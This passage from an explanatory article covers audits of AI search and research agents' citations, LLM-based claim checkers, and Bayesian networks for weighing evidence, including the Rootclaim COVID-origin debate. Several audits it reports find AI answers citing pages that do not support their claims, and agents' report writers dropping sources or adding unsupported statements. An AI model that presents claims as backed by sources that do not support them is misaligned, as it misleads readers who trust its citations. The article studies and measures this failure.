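| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More searching made the citations less accurate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of facts supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic.

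Two scoring rules probably make the results in the last column look worse than a careful reader would judge them. The scoring applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the citation was only for the last sentence. The judge also scored each sentence against one cited page at a time, so a sentence that took half its facts from each of two pages could fail twice.

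*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ran 303 questions through nine search and research systems in August 2025 and measured the share of citations whose page supported the statement. The share was 79% for GPT-5 Deep Research, 72% for YouChat's research mode, 62% for Copilot Think Deeper, 58% for Perplexity's research mode and 50% for Gemini Deep Research (the paper's text gives 40%). For GPT-5 with ordinary web search, it was 31%.

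Two audits of Google's AI Overviews found very different rates of unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues collected overviews for trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims, of which 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages didn't address 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google on 16–18 September 2026. The cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements that could be checked, or an estimated 56.7% after a correction for the checker's strictness. In one case, the overview for a parent whose child had bumped their head included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

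Health questions are harder than trending searches, but the tests also differed. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages attached to the statement. The second test is stricter, and it is the one a reader does by clicking the link beside a sentence.

Error rates also look worse when they are counted per answer rather than per claim. The overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained about 13 claims each. If the unsupported 11% of claims were scattered at random, 78% of overviews would contain at least one (the true figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster). *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a project of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is the largest recent study of news answers, and it counted whole answers. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers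 from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, one of the broadcasters that took part, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 45% had a significant problem of some kind. According to an EBU press release (2025), 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, largely because of poor sourcing.

Checking that a source supports a claim doesn't establish whether the claim is true. Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against physician-written criteria, and the grades had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the citations supported the claims. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the others. This may be because Gemini wrote the answers from its training and found pages to cite afterwards, but an audit of citations can't show whether it based its answers on those pages.

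Some errors arise when text passes from one model to another inside a research agent. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) compares each model's output with its input in three open-source agents. Models that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15% of the sampled sentences, while one that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the model that assembled the report. About 31% of that model's errors were statements its input didn't support, and the rest were citation errors, such as dropping a source. In either case, someone who checks only the finished report would see an uncited sentence and couldn't tell whether the evidence ever existed.

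### Splitting, retrieving and scoring

Most support-checking programs split a text into small statements, retrieve passages for each one and score how well the passages support it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* applies this method to medical answers so that a doctor can trace and correct a single fact.

Splitting a claim carelessly can hide the error that splitting should expose. If a program splits the Oscars claim into "the ceremony ends around 10:30 p.m." and "the ceremony is on 15 March 2026", a checker can find a page that supports each half. The first half needs to include the year. Xu and colleagues therefore required every claim to make sense on its own, and they tested their splitter on 100 overviews. Only 24 of its 1,379 claims were faulty, but it left out 273 facts, about a sixth of the total, and those facts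 would go unchecked.

*Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2026) describes a system that turns the routine into a tree of probabilities. GPT-4o splits a claim into parts, usually two, and keeps splitting until the parts can't be divided further. "The hurricane affected Barbuda, Cuba, and Haiti", for example, becomes three claims. Separately, language and vision models write short observations about the source, which may be a text, a video or a database. Each observation links to the lines or frames it came from. For each small claim, a retrieval model picks the most relevant observations, typically 3 to 10.

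Scoring imitates a habit that psychologists call anchoring and adjustment. GPT-4o first gives the claim a score from 0 to 100 based on a brief summary of the situation, then revises the score as it reads the observations one at a time. The scores can be combined up the tree with the rule for two statements that must both be true:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid O) = P(A \mid B, O) \times P(B \mid O)$$

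Here *O* stands for the observations. If *B* has a probability of 90%, and *A* has a probability of 80% given *B*, the claim that both are true has a probability of 72%.

One branch from the paper shows what a reader can catch with the trace. The source is a video about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the branch ends with the small claim "The first photons will be captured on Webb's primary camera." The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the likelihood ratio that each change in score implies.

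| Observation | Score after reading it | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The Ariane 6 rocket is visible in the image. | 30% | – |
| The Webb telescope is shown in its deployment configuration. | 70% | 5.4 |
| The Webb telescope's name is spelled out on the rocket's side. | 80% | 1.7 |

None of the observations mentions photons or a camera. They show that the video is about Webb, but they would fit a claim about its sunshield or its fuel equally well. Even so, the second observation has a higher ratio than a positive X-ray has in the lung-cancer network, which is 4.5. The first observation is also wrong, since Webb flew on an Ariane 5. A reader can find both faults in a minute because the claim, the observations and the scores are side by side. But Bonsai itself gave 80% to a claim that fails the third check.

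Bonsai's tests measure how often it picks the right answer from a list, so the results don't reveal this weakness. If the wrong answers are about other events, Bonsai may be able to pick the right one just by recognising the topic.

| Test | Bonsai | Bonsai with an extra step | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 school science questions | 87.7% | 95.6% (GPT-4o picks the answer from the scored parts) | 96.0% (GPT-4o from memory, on a related set) |
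| 1,000 questions about TV episodes | 65.5% | 68.8% (same step) | 57.8% (best of the other systems) |
| 46 videos of news events | 76% | 89% (second look at the video) | 87% (best video model); 93% (average person) |

On the science questions, the method closes most of its gap to GPT-4o only when GPT-4o makes the final choice, and Sanders and Van Durme acknowledge that this makes the method less transparent. A person can't recompute that choice from the scores. The lead over the best video model amounts to about one video out of only 46. The second look, which searches the source again for evidence of the small claims, also needs care outside a test. It is fair when five rival answers get the same treatment, but a claim checked alone has no rival to compare it with, and a model told what to look for may find it even if it isn't there.

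### Papers as graphs of claims and evidence

A scientific paper is a chain of claims, so one weak step near the start can undermine its conclusion. *Plato's Cave* (Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a paper into a graph of up to 16 short excerpts. Each excerpt has one of ten roles, such as hypothesis, method, evidence, counterevidence or conclusion, and arrows show which excerpts depend on which. Agents then search the web and rate each excerpt on six qualities, including the credibility of its sources and the strength of its evidence. The system passes trust along the arrows, so a poorly supported excerpt lowers the trust in everything that depends on it.

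Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues tried the system on 104 papers in economics, computing and psychology that people had roughly labelled good, neutral or bad. After they tuned it on those same papers, it scored a good paper above a bad one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure may well be lower on new papers, and they didn't compare the system with any other method. The labels also describe whole papers, so agreement with them is little evidence that any particular excerpt or arrow is right. Part of each arrow's score comes from how many words two excerpts share, which rewards a common topic, as Bonsai did with the telescope.

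The trust scores aren't probabilities and shouldn't be used as such in a belief network. The graph is more useful for showing a reviewer which excerpt a conclusion rests on, so they can read that one first. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly recommends that research agents link each important claim to its evidence and leave any contradictions between sources visible. Plato's Cave is cheap but slow, with a median time of 65 minutes and a cost of about $0.15 per paper.

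### When the checker is also a language model

Language models make it affordable to check every citation. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had to compare a statement with a page about 80,000 times, which they could not have paid people to do. The audits compared the models' judgments with people's on small samples.

| Audit | Checker | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 100 claims | 98% |
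| Agnoli and colleagues | HallOumi, a small specialised model | 100 statements | 81% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 50 sentences | 76% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 | 100 statements | Correlation of 0.62 |

The figures aren't a ranking, because Hirsch and colleagues asked for one of six labels and Agnoli and colleagues asked for one of two. Grok's 98% may also overstate how well it did, because the people who reviewed its verdicts worked from the references it had matched to each claim. They could more easily confirm a verdict than find a passage Grok had overlooked.

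Agreement on average matters less than whether the checker catches the first model's errors. Two models trained on much the same text may both have learned a familiar fact and wrongly report that a page states it. Both may miss the same qualifier. If the program that extracts text from web pages loses a table, neither model receives it. As an invented example, suppose 10% of citations are bad and a checker catches 90% of those, so 1% of all citations are bad and uncaught. If half of the bad citations come from misreadings that the checker shares, and it catches none of those but still catches 90% of the rest, the uncaught share rises to 5.5%.

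A checker from another company should share fewer of these habits, though it will lack the lost table too. *DeepTRACE* had GPT-5 judge GPT-5's own products. GPT-5 Deep Research came first, which could reflect leniency, but GPT-5 with web search came last, so favouritism alone can't explain the ranking. As a safeguard, Hirsch and colleagues required the checker to quote the supporting passages and used an ordinary program to confirm that the quotations appear word for word in the input. This catches invented quotations, but the checker can still misunderstand a real one.

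### Sampling for human review

In the test by Rao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research gave an average of 113 links per question, which is more than most people will read. Reviewers can still learn a lot by checking a sample of them.

Checking a random sample of citations gives an estimate of how often they fail to support their claims. If 60 randomly chosen citations all support their claims, the failure rate is probably below 5%. Dividing 3 by the number checked gives this upper limit with 95% confidence. If about half fail, a sample of 100 estimates the rate to within about 10 percentage points. The sample should come from many reports, because citations in the same report tend to have similar faults. It should also include statements without citations, since 20.8% of all statements in the health overviews were factual claims with no source.

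Having people code a small sample can also correct the results of an automatic checker run on the full set. Agnoli and colleagues had people code 100 statements, and the totals they reported imply the following counts.

| | People: supported | People: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Checker: supported | 51 | 3 |
| Checker: unsupported | 16 | 30 |

The checker recognised 51 of the 67 supported statements (76.1%) and 30 of the 33 unsupported ones (90.9%). Across the whole audit it passed 47.1% of statements. A standard correction then gives the share that people would have passed:

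$$\frac{0.471 + 0.909 - 1}{0.761 + 0.909 - 1} \approx 0.567$$

This is the 56.7% reported above. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, mostly because 100 statements are too few to measure the checker's errors precisely.

Reviewers should sample rare verdicts separately. Xu and colleagues reviewed 20 claims for each of their five labels, because a random sample of 100 would have included only one or two claims whose sources disagreed. This left few reviews for the most common label, "Clear", which covered 82,933 claims. The label was too generous for one of the 20 claims that people reviewed, which is compatible with a true error rate as high as 25%. Anyone who mainly wants the overall error rate should therefore review more claims labeled "Clear".

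Reviewers should check the citations that most affect the result, even if they aren't in the random sample. For the smoker in the lung-cancer network, a report that is right 95% of the time raises the probability of cancer from 3.2% to 11%, so a doctor should check that report before checking the source of a number that hardly affects the result. Reviewers should leave these hand-picked citations out when estimating the failure rate, because they aren't typical.

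Hirsch and colleagues had two people label each sentence separately and a third settle disagreements. Hiding the checker's verdict until the reviewers have given theirs also helps. Sources that won't open need their own category. Rao and colleagues could not classify 10 to 20% of links automatically, but when they tried 600 of these in a real browser, 89% led to a live page or one that was blocking automated visitors. Counting all the unclassified links as dead would have greatly overstated the number of dead links.

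## Building the network and finding its numbers

Once people have checked the observations, somebody has to draw the arrows that connect them to the hypothesis and fill in the probability tables. A mistake in either step can distort the conclusion as much as a misquoted source. For example, counting one X-ray twice triples the smoker's probability of cancer.

### What arrows and missing arrows assert

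*Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (Rahul and Chowdhury, 2026) lists four sources for a network's arrows: an existing probabilistic model, a physical or empirical model, expert judgement, and an algorithm that searches data for dependencies. Builders usually point arrows from cause to effect. It is easier to say how often cancer produces a positive X-ray than how often a positive X-ray means cancer, and the first figure should be much the same at two hospitals even if one sees far more cancer. Data can't always settle the direction. Records that cover only cancer and X-ray results fit an arrow in either direction equally well.

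A missing arrow represents an assumption of conditional independence, which a builder can test by questioning a specialist. For X-ray and Breathlessness, the builder can ask a doctor, "Suppose you already knew whether this patient has cancer. Would breathlessness change how likely you think a positive X-ray is?" A doctor who thinks of pneumonia, which can cause both, will say yes, and the network then needs a node for pneumonia.

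Smoking and pollution, two causes of the same effect, are independent in the lung-cancer network until someone learns that the patient has cancer. Among patients with cancer, 83% smoke, but the figure is only 52% among those who also live in polluted air, because the pollution partly explains the disease. Anyone who studied only the records of cancer patients would find that smoking and pollution tend not to occur together, and might wrongly add an arrow between them.

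Language models can also propose arrows. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on known networks by counting the arrows that someone would have to add, remove or reverse to correct the model's answer. The best prompting method made no errors on Asia, a small network about chest disease, and averaged 0.6 errors on Cancer, the five-node network used here. It averaged 35.6 errors on Insurance, which has 52 arrows. Rahul and Chowdhury cite a warning from Babakov and colleagues that models may have seen the famous networks in training, so the good results may partly reflect memory.

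*A Neurosymbolic Approach for Explainable Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) describes another way to pool answers. The method prompts a model many times for a whole network, then adds arrows one at a time, starting with the most frequent and skipping any that would close a loop, because a belief network can't contain one. An arrow that appears in nine out of ten answers may still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake consistently.

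### Three origins for the numbers

A node's probability table grows quickly as parents are added. A yes-or-no node with four parents, each with three values, needs $3^4 = 81$ probabilities. (Rahul and Chowdhury print 27, which is the count for three parents.) A common shortcut, the noisy-OR, assumes that each cause acts separately. In the cancer table, the risk is 0.1% with neither cause, 3% with smoking alone and 2% with pollution alone. If the two act separately, a patient exposed to both avoids cancer with probability 0.97 × 0.98 / 0.999, which makes the risk 4.8%, compared with 5% in the table. For four yes-or-no causes, the shortcut needs 5 numbers instead of 16, but it will be wrong if two causes strengthen each other's effects.

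| Origin | Cost | How errors show | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Enough cases for every row, which is hard for rare diseases | Zeros and erratic values in rows with few cases; poor results in a new population | The count behind each row, and who the cases were |
| Expert judgement | Specialists' time, plus the work of vetting them and combining their answers | Disagreement between experts; ranges that are too narrow | Names, dates, the exact question, and each answer before averaging |
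| A language model | Computing, usually the cheapest of the three | Often not at all, since a bad number looks like a good one | The model version, the prompt, every raw answer and the rule for combining them |

Even a large data set has few cases for some rows of a table. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) takes its tables from a US health survey and requires at least 100 respondents for each combination of characteristics. That minimum is sensible for common conditions but gives imprecise estimates for rare ones. If 3 of 100 smokers have cancer, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. Non-smokers in clean air have a 0.1% risk, so a sample of 100 would usually include no one with cancer. If the builder copied that zero into the table, the network would give these patients no chance of cancer, whatever their X-rays showed.

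The usual repair is to add imaginary cases. If a prior guess $q$ counts for as much as $\alpha$ cases, and $c$ of $n$ real patients have cancer, the estimate is

$$p = \frac{\alpha q + c}{\alpha + n}$$

If none of 100 patients has cancer, adding one imaginary patient with cancer and one without raises the estimate to 1 out of 102, or about 1%, which is ten times too high. Adding an expert's guess of 0.3% instead, weighted as if it came from 100 patients, gives 0.15%. Readers can use the formula to see how much of the estimate is guesswork, provided that the record includes the guess $q$ and its weight $\alpha$.

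Rahul and Chowdhury cite a review of 102 project management studies, which concluded that relying on experts for the numbers made the networks unreliable. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) collects some remedies from psychology. People overstate their precision less when they have to spread probability over the whole range of possible values. The average of two estimates from one person is more accurate than a single estimate, and it improves further if the person assumes the first was wrong before making the second. *Hearsay or Fact?* asks language models for five estimates but doesn't require them to differ, because it is useful to know if all five are nearly identical.

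Someone needs to be responsible for the network's arrows and numbers, wherever they come from, for example the experts and officials in Leonelli's governance layer. The same design keeps the income and residency nodes active at the start of a benefits case, because a model that misread the file might otherwise drop the node that would have exposed the mistake.

### How good are a language model's numbers?

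Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, gave eight models the arrows and node descriptions of 80 published networks and asked for every probability. They scored the answers by Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $P$ is the published probability of a complete scenario and $Q$ is the probability the model's numbers imply. A perfect match scores 0. The penalty is heavy when a model treats something that does happen as nearly impossible.

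Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closer to the published networks than a weak baseline that gives every value of a node the same probability. In the lung-cancer network, this baseline would give every patient a 50% chance of cancer and treat a positive X-ray as no evidence. Still, the models were using the meaning of the questions, because their accuracy fell almost to that of random numbers when the researchers swapped the names of the nodes. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best where the true probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and worst where they were more even, as an overconfident estimator would. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

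Asking for each value's probability separately and then scaling the answers to add up to 100% worked best. If a model gives 90% for "yes" and 30% for "no", scaling changes them to 75% and 25%. A reviewer should see the original pair, because it shows that the model's answers were inconsistent.

The estimates were most useful as the prior guess in the formula above. GPT-4o's numbers combined with 3 cases came closer to the published networks than 30 cases did alone. With 10,000 cases, the data alone did best. Nafar and colleagues drew these cases from the published networks, so the data had none of the bias of real records. They also tested networks on classifying cases from nine real data sets, and measured success by the F1 score, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.50.

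| Where the numbers came from | 10 cases | 20 cases | All training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Data and GPT-4o's estimates | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

GPT-4o's estimates alone averaged 0.57, but their scores varied widely. They scored 0.87 on one set of heart-disease cases, better than the full data (0.83), but 0.24 on votes in the US Congress, where the full data reached 0.94. Both methods' scores in the columns for 10 and 20 cases are inflated, because an algorithm had already chosen the arrows using all the training data.

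Nafar and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen the published networks, and they say that beating the uniform baseline doesn't make a model's numbers fit for safety-critical use. For a medical network, the estimates are a reasonable starting point for rows with no data, and each needs to be labeled as a starting estimate made without data.

Rahul and Chowdhury put each question to a panel of AI personas, drop the most extreme answers, and average the rest. This reduces noise, but personas that run on the same model share its errors. The researchers then generate synthetic cases from the finished network and re-estimate its tables from those cases. This can't correct a wrong number, because the cases are generated from the network's existing numbers.

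### Counting one X-ray twice

Suppose the smoker's file contains a radiologist's report of a positive X-ray and a discharge letter that mentions the same X-ray. Both are accurate. A system that treats them as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 4.5 twice:

$$\frac{0.032}{0.968} \times 4.5 \times 4.5 \approx 0.67$$

Counting two write-ups of the same finding as separate evidence gives a probability of 40%, when the correct figure is 13%. A third write-up would raise it to 75% and a fourth to 93%, although nobody has examined the patient again. Systems that search for documents are especially prone to this error because they can easily find many copies of one finding.

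As with the two radiologists' reports, the repair is to make the X-ray node a shared parent of both write-ups. The combined likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{not } H)}$$

where $H$ is cancer, $E_1$ the report and $E_2$ the letter. Once the report has established that the X-ray is positive, an accurate letter will mention it whether or not the patient has cancer. The second ratio is therefore 1, and the posterior stays at 13%.

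A new test can also repeat old information. Suppose a second X-ray is also positive, and most false positives come from old scars, which show up every time. As an invented example, say 15% of patients without cancer have such a scar, and random errors make up the rest of the 20% false-positive rate. A patient without cancer then has a 15.3% chance of two positive X-rays, compared with 4% if the results were independent. For a patient with cancer, the chance is still 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The combined ratio is therefore 5.3 instead of 20, and the second X-ray raises the probability of cancer only from 13% to 15%. Adding a "scar" node with arrows to both X-rays would account for this dependence.

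A builder can find such links by asking, for any two observations, whether learning that one was wrong would reduce trust in the other. *ANCHOR* adds hidden nodes to capture dependence between factors, and someone has to check those nodes too.

### Finding the numbers that matter

Sensitivity analysis means changing a number and seeing how much the conclusion changes. For the smoker with a positive X-ray, lowering the false-positive rate from 20% to 10% raises the probability of cancer from 13.0% to 22.9%, and lowering it to 5% raises the probability to 37.3%. Repeating this for all ten numbers in the network shows which ones are worth a reviewer's time.

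| Number | Value | Posterior if halved | Posterior if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray positive without cancer | 20% | 22.9% | 6.9% |
| Cancer risk for smokers in clean air | 3% | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| X-ray positive with cancer | 90% | 6.9% | 14.2% (at 100%, the maximum) |
| Cancer risk for smokers in polluted air | 5% | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| Share of patients in polluted air | 10% | 12.6% | 13.7% |
| The other five | – | 13.0% | 13.0% |

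Half the numbers have no effect for this patient, though the list would be different for another. The doctor already knows that this patient smokes, so the share of smokers and the risks for non-smokers don't matter, and the breathlessness table has no effect until somebody records whether the patient is breathless.

Halving and doubling each number is only a first pass. It is better to vary each number over the range its source supports, since a figure from a large trial may be off by very little while a guess could be off by a factor of ten. Several numbers can also be wrong at once. Doubling the false-positive rate and halving the risk in clean air gives 4%, while halving the rate and doubling the risk gives 36%. Whether this matters depends on the decision. If the doctor would order a scan at anything above 5%, no single change in the table would alter the plan, but the first pair of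 changes would. Varying the numbers also does not test the arrows, so it would not have revealed that the 40% came from counting one X-ray twice. A builder has to test doubtful arrows separately, by adding or removing them.

An early proposal would have automated much of this for intelligence analysts. *Combining Facts and Expert Opinion in Analytical Models* (Valtorta, Byrnes and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of an analyst who argues that a terrorist has access to the New York Stock Exchange. There is a 95% chance that one suspect has access, a 75% chance that the suspect shares a flat with a second person, and a 90% chance that the second person belongs to a terrorist group. The analyst assumes that flatmates of this kind work together. The system multiplies the three probabilities to get 64% and identifies the shared flat as the main source of doubt. It also finds a colleague who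 has independent evidence and another who has the same evidence but trusts it more.

The example contains an arithmetic error. The colleague's independent evidence makes it 75% probable that the suspect is a terrorist, and Valtorta and colleagues give 92% as the new probability of the conclusion. But 92% is the probability that the suspect is a terrorist by either route. They apparently forgot to multiply it by the 95% for access, which would give 87%. A reader can find the error with a pocket calculator because the example includes every number.

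### The Rootclaim debate

The COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, a city with a major coronavirus laboratory, and many of the first known patients had links to a market that sold wildlife. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that gives each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio and multiplies the ratios. Rootclaim concluded that the virus had leaked from the laboratory. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on that conclusion, and Peter Miller, a programmer, accepted. After three debates totaling 15 hours, two judges with scientific training decided that the virus had come from an animal. The blogger Scott Alexander followed all three debates and compared six people's odds on the virus's origin in *Practically-A-Book Review*.

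| Analyst | Odds |
|---|---|
| Wilf | 500 to 1 for a laboratory leak |
| Alexander | 17 to 1 for an animal origin |
| Daniel Filan, another viewer | 25 to 1 for an animal origin |
| Will van Treuren, judge | 300 to 1 for an animal origin |
| Eric Stansifer, judge | 1,300 to 1 for an animal origin |
| Miller | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for an animal origin |

The estimates span 23 orders of magnitude only because they include Miller's odds, which Miller gave to mock a figure of 700 million to one that Wilf mentioned in the debate. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander apologised for presenting those odds as a serious estimate. Without them, the range is still nearly six orders of magnitude, and the four people who had no side in the debate differ by a factor of about 80.

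Some of the disagreement was about facts. Wilf cited a Mr Chen, who had no link to the market and seemed to have fallen ill on 8 December 2019, three days before the first confirmed market case. Miller replied that Chen had gone to hospital that day for dental trouble and caught the virus there on the 16th. Good hospital records could settle this. Other facts remain in dispute. Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, rejects an influential argument that the locations of early cases point to the market.

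The largest gap was in the likelihood ratio for the early cluster at the market, which both sides accepted had occurred. Miller argued that a leaked virus could have surfaced anywhere, and that its chance of surfacing at the market was 1 in 10,000 because about that share of people in Wuhan worked there. Wilf answered that crowded, wet seafood markets had started several later outbreaks, and that an animal virus could also have surfaced elsewhere, so the cluster hardly favoured either side. Alexander started with a ratio of 10,000 in favour of an animal origin, reduced it twice and settled on 500. According to Rootclaim, treating the cluster as negligible would change the result of Alexander's own table to a 94% probability of a leak. Weissman's *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* does a similar calculation for all the market evidence, which Alexander had counted as a factor of 2,200. Removing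 that evidence changes Alexander's odds from 17 to 1 for an animal origin to 130 to 1 for a leak.

Weissman objects to any ratio that large when the data or the model behind it might be wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that doctors mostly looked for cases around the market, and that a leaked virus would then have seemed to start there half the time (both numbers are invented). The probability of seeing the cluster after a leak is then

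$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{1}{40}$$

so the ratio can't exceed about 40, however carefully someone worked out the 1 in 10,000. Alexander accepts the principle but warns that it is easy to overdo. Someone who thinks of 100 ways the sun might fail to rise and modestly gives each a 1% chance will conclude that it has only a 36% chance of rising tomorrow.

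It also matters that everyone discounts in the same way. Wilf had limited one of Rootclaim's strongest points, an unusual insertion in the virus's genome, to a factor of 20, though he thought he could have argued for a million. He complains in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024) that the judges weighed such cautious figures against Miller's extreme ones. The judges said the numbers only supplemented their own judgement.

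Dependence between steps was a third problem. Miller's slide multiplied the probabilities of about twenty steps that a leak would have required. Alexander gives an example in which scientists have a 1 in 10 chance of choosing one odd genetic sequence and a 1 in 20 chance of adding another odd feature. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200. But scientists who make the first choice may be following a plan that makes the second likely. If the second has a probability of one half given the first, the chance of both is 1 in 20. Over twenty steps, errors of this size would make the final probability absurdly low.

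The economist Andrew Levin later multiplied four ratios (2.3, 20, 27 and 12) to get 14,900 to 1 for a leak. The last two ratios concern cases with and without links to the same market, so multiplying them is correct only if the two patterns are independent under each hypothesis, or if one ratio already accounts for the other. The statistician Andrew Gelman, asked whether the analysis was sound, answered "I don't know". In *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*, Gelman (2025) sees a more basic difficulty in that it is unclear what should count as data, and "lab leak" and "market" each cover many different stories, under which the same evidence has different probabilities.

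Explicit numbers are useful because they showed where people disagreed. Anyone can see that Wilf and Alexander disagree about the market cluster, and can study that one question. Alexander also notes that ordinary disagreements may be just as wide. If two people are each 99% sure of opposite answers, their odds differ by a factor of about 10,000, but people don't usually write those odds down.

However, the final odds look more precise than the method was. Alexander's first calculation contained errors and gave a 99.999% probability of an animal origin. He planned to ignore it and keep his own estimate of about 90%. When the corrected calculation gave about 95%, he called its closeness to his estimate a coincidence. An analyst who would have overruled the calculation isn't basing the belief on it, and readers who see only the 95% can't tell.

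The virus's origin is still in dispute, so nobody can score the six estimates against the truth. Alexander suggested testing whether the method is at least repeatable by training five people to use it, having them work separately on the same question, and comparing their answers. Wilf doubted that this would persuade a wide audience, but had no better idea.

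## Computing the belief and testing the machine's reasoning

Once a network has its arrows and numbers, ordinary software can calculate the posterior. Alternatively, people can give the evidence to a language model and ask how probable the hypothesis is. That works even on questions for which nobody has built a network, but people then have to find out whether the language model's belief follows from the evidence.

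A person can do the software's calculation by hand on a small network. It adds up the probabilities of all the complete scenarios that fit the observations, then finds the share of that total that comes from scenarios in which the hypothesis is true. Suppose the smoker with a positive X-ray is also breathless. Pollution and cancer are still unknown, so four scenarios fit the observations.

| Pollution | Cancer | Patients per 100,000 |
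|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 88 |
| Low | Yes | 474 |
| High | No | 171 |
| Low | No | 1,571 |

Of these 2,304 patients, 562 have cancer, so the probability is 24.4%. Each additional unknown yes-or-no node doubles the number of scenarios, so 30 of them give over a billion. For large networks, software uses the missing arrows to avoid listing every scenario, or estimates the answer from a random sample.

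A language model can also supply the parts of the calculation and leave the arithmetic to software. In *BIRD*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had a model propose the relevant factors and a Bayesian network combine them, and they report estimates 30% better than those the model gave directly. *BayesPath* (2026) describes an agent that reads pathology slides, updates an explicit belief after every observation, and answers from that belief. It draws on tempering, a correction for double counting that reduces each observation's influence, typically by raising its likelihood ratio to a power below 1. If two write-ups of one X-ray each get a power of ½, their combined ratio is √4.5 × √4.5 = 4.5, which is correct. The same power would undercount two independent findings, so when the builder knows that two write-ups share an X-ray, it is better to include that X-ray as a node in the network.

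### Bets that lose whatever happens

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran the most detailed recent test of whether language models can do the updating themselves. They first checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 in one conversation, and an 88% chance that it would not in another. Someone who treated these as fair prices would pay 35 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the blockade or quarantine happened and 88 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it didn't. The two tickets together cost $1.23 and always pay $1, so the buyer loses 23 cents either way. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and it is possible only if the probabilities break the rules of probability.

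The researchers tested whether three models followed three rules of probability, using ten sets of questions for each rule. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Two wordings of the same event must get the same probability. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of the sets. Gemini, for example, gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, but a 90% chance that it would close below $140. When they asked the related questions in one conversation, the rate of violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. It also fell for Qwen 2.5 32B.

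The test is strict, because it counts a one-percentage-point difference as a violation and the models' answers vary randomly from run to run. One pair of wordings also differs in meaning, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. The models may do better within one conversation because they can see an earlier answer, such as 35%, and subtract it from 100%. This makes the two answers coherent but is no evidence that 35% was right.

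Another rule is that the probability before a test must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Before the X-ray, the average patient in the lung-cancer network has a 1.16% probability of cancer. About 21% of patients get a positive result, which raises it to 5.0%, and the other 79% get a negative result, which lowers it to 0.15%. The weighted average of 5.0% and 0.15% is 1.16%. A model that answers 1% before the X-ray, 10% after a positive result and 0.5% after a negative result gives inconsistent answers, because the weighted average of the last two is about 2.5%. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* uses a general form of this rule to test models' reported beliefs.

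### Updating with and without reasoning

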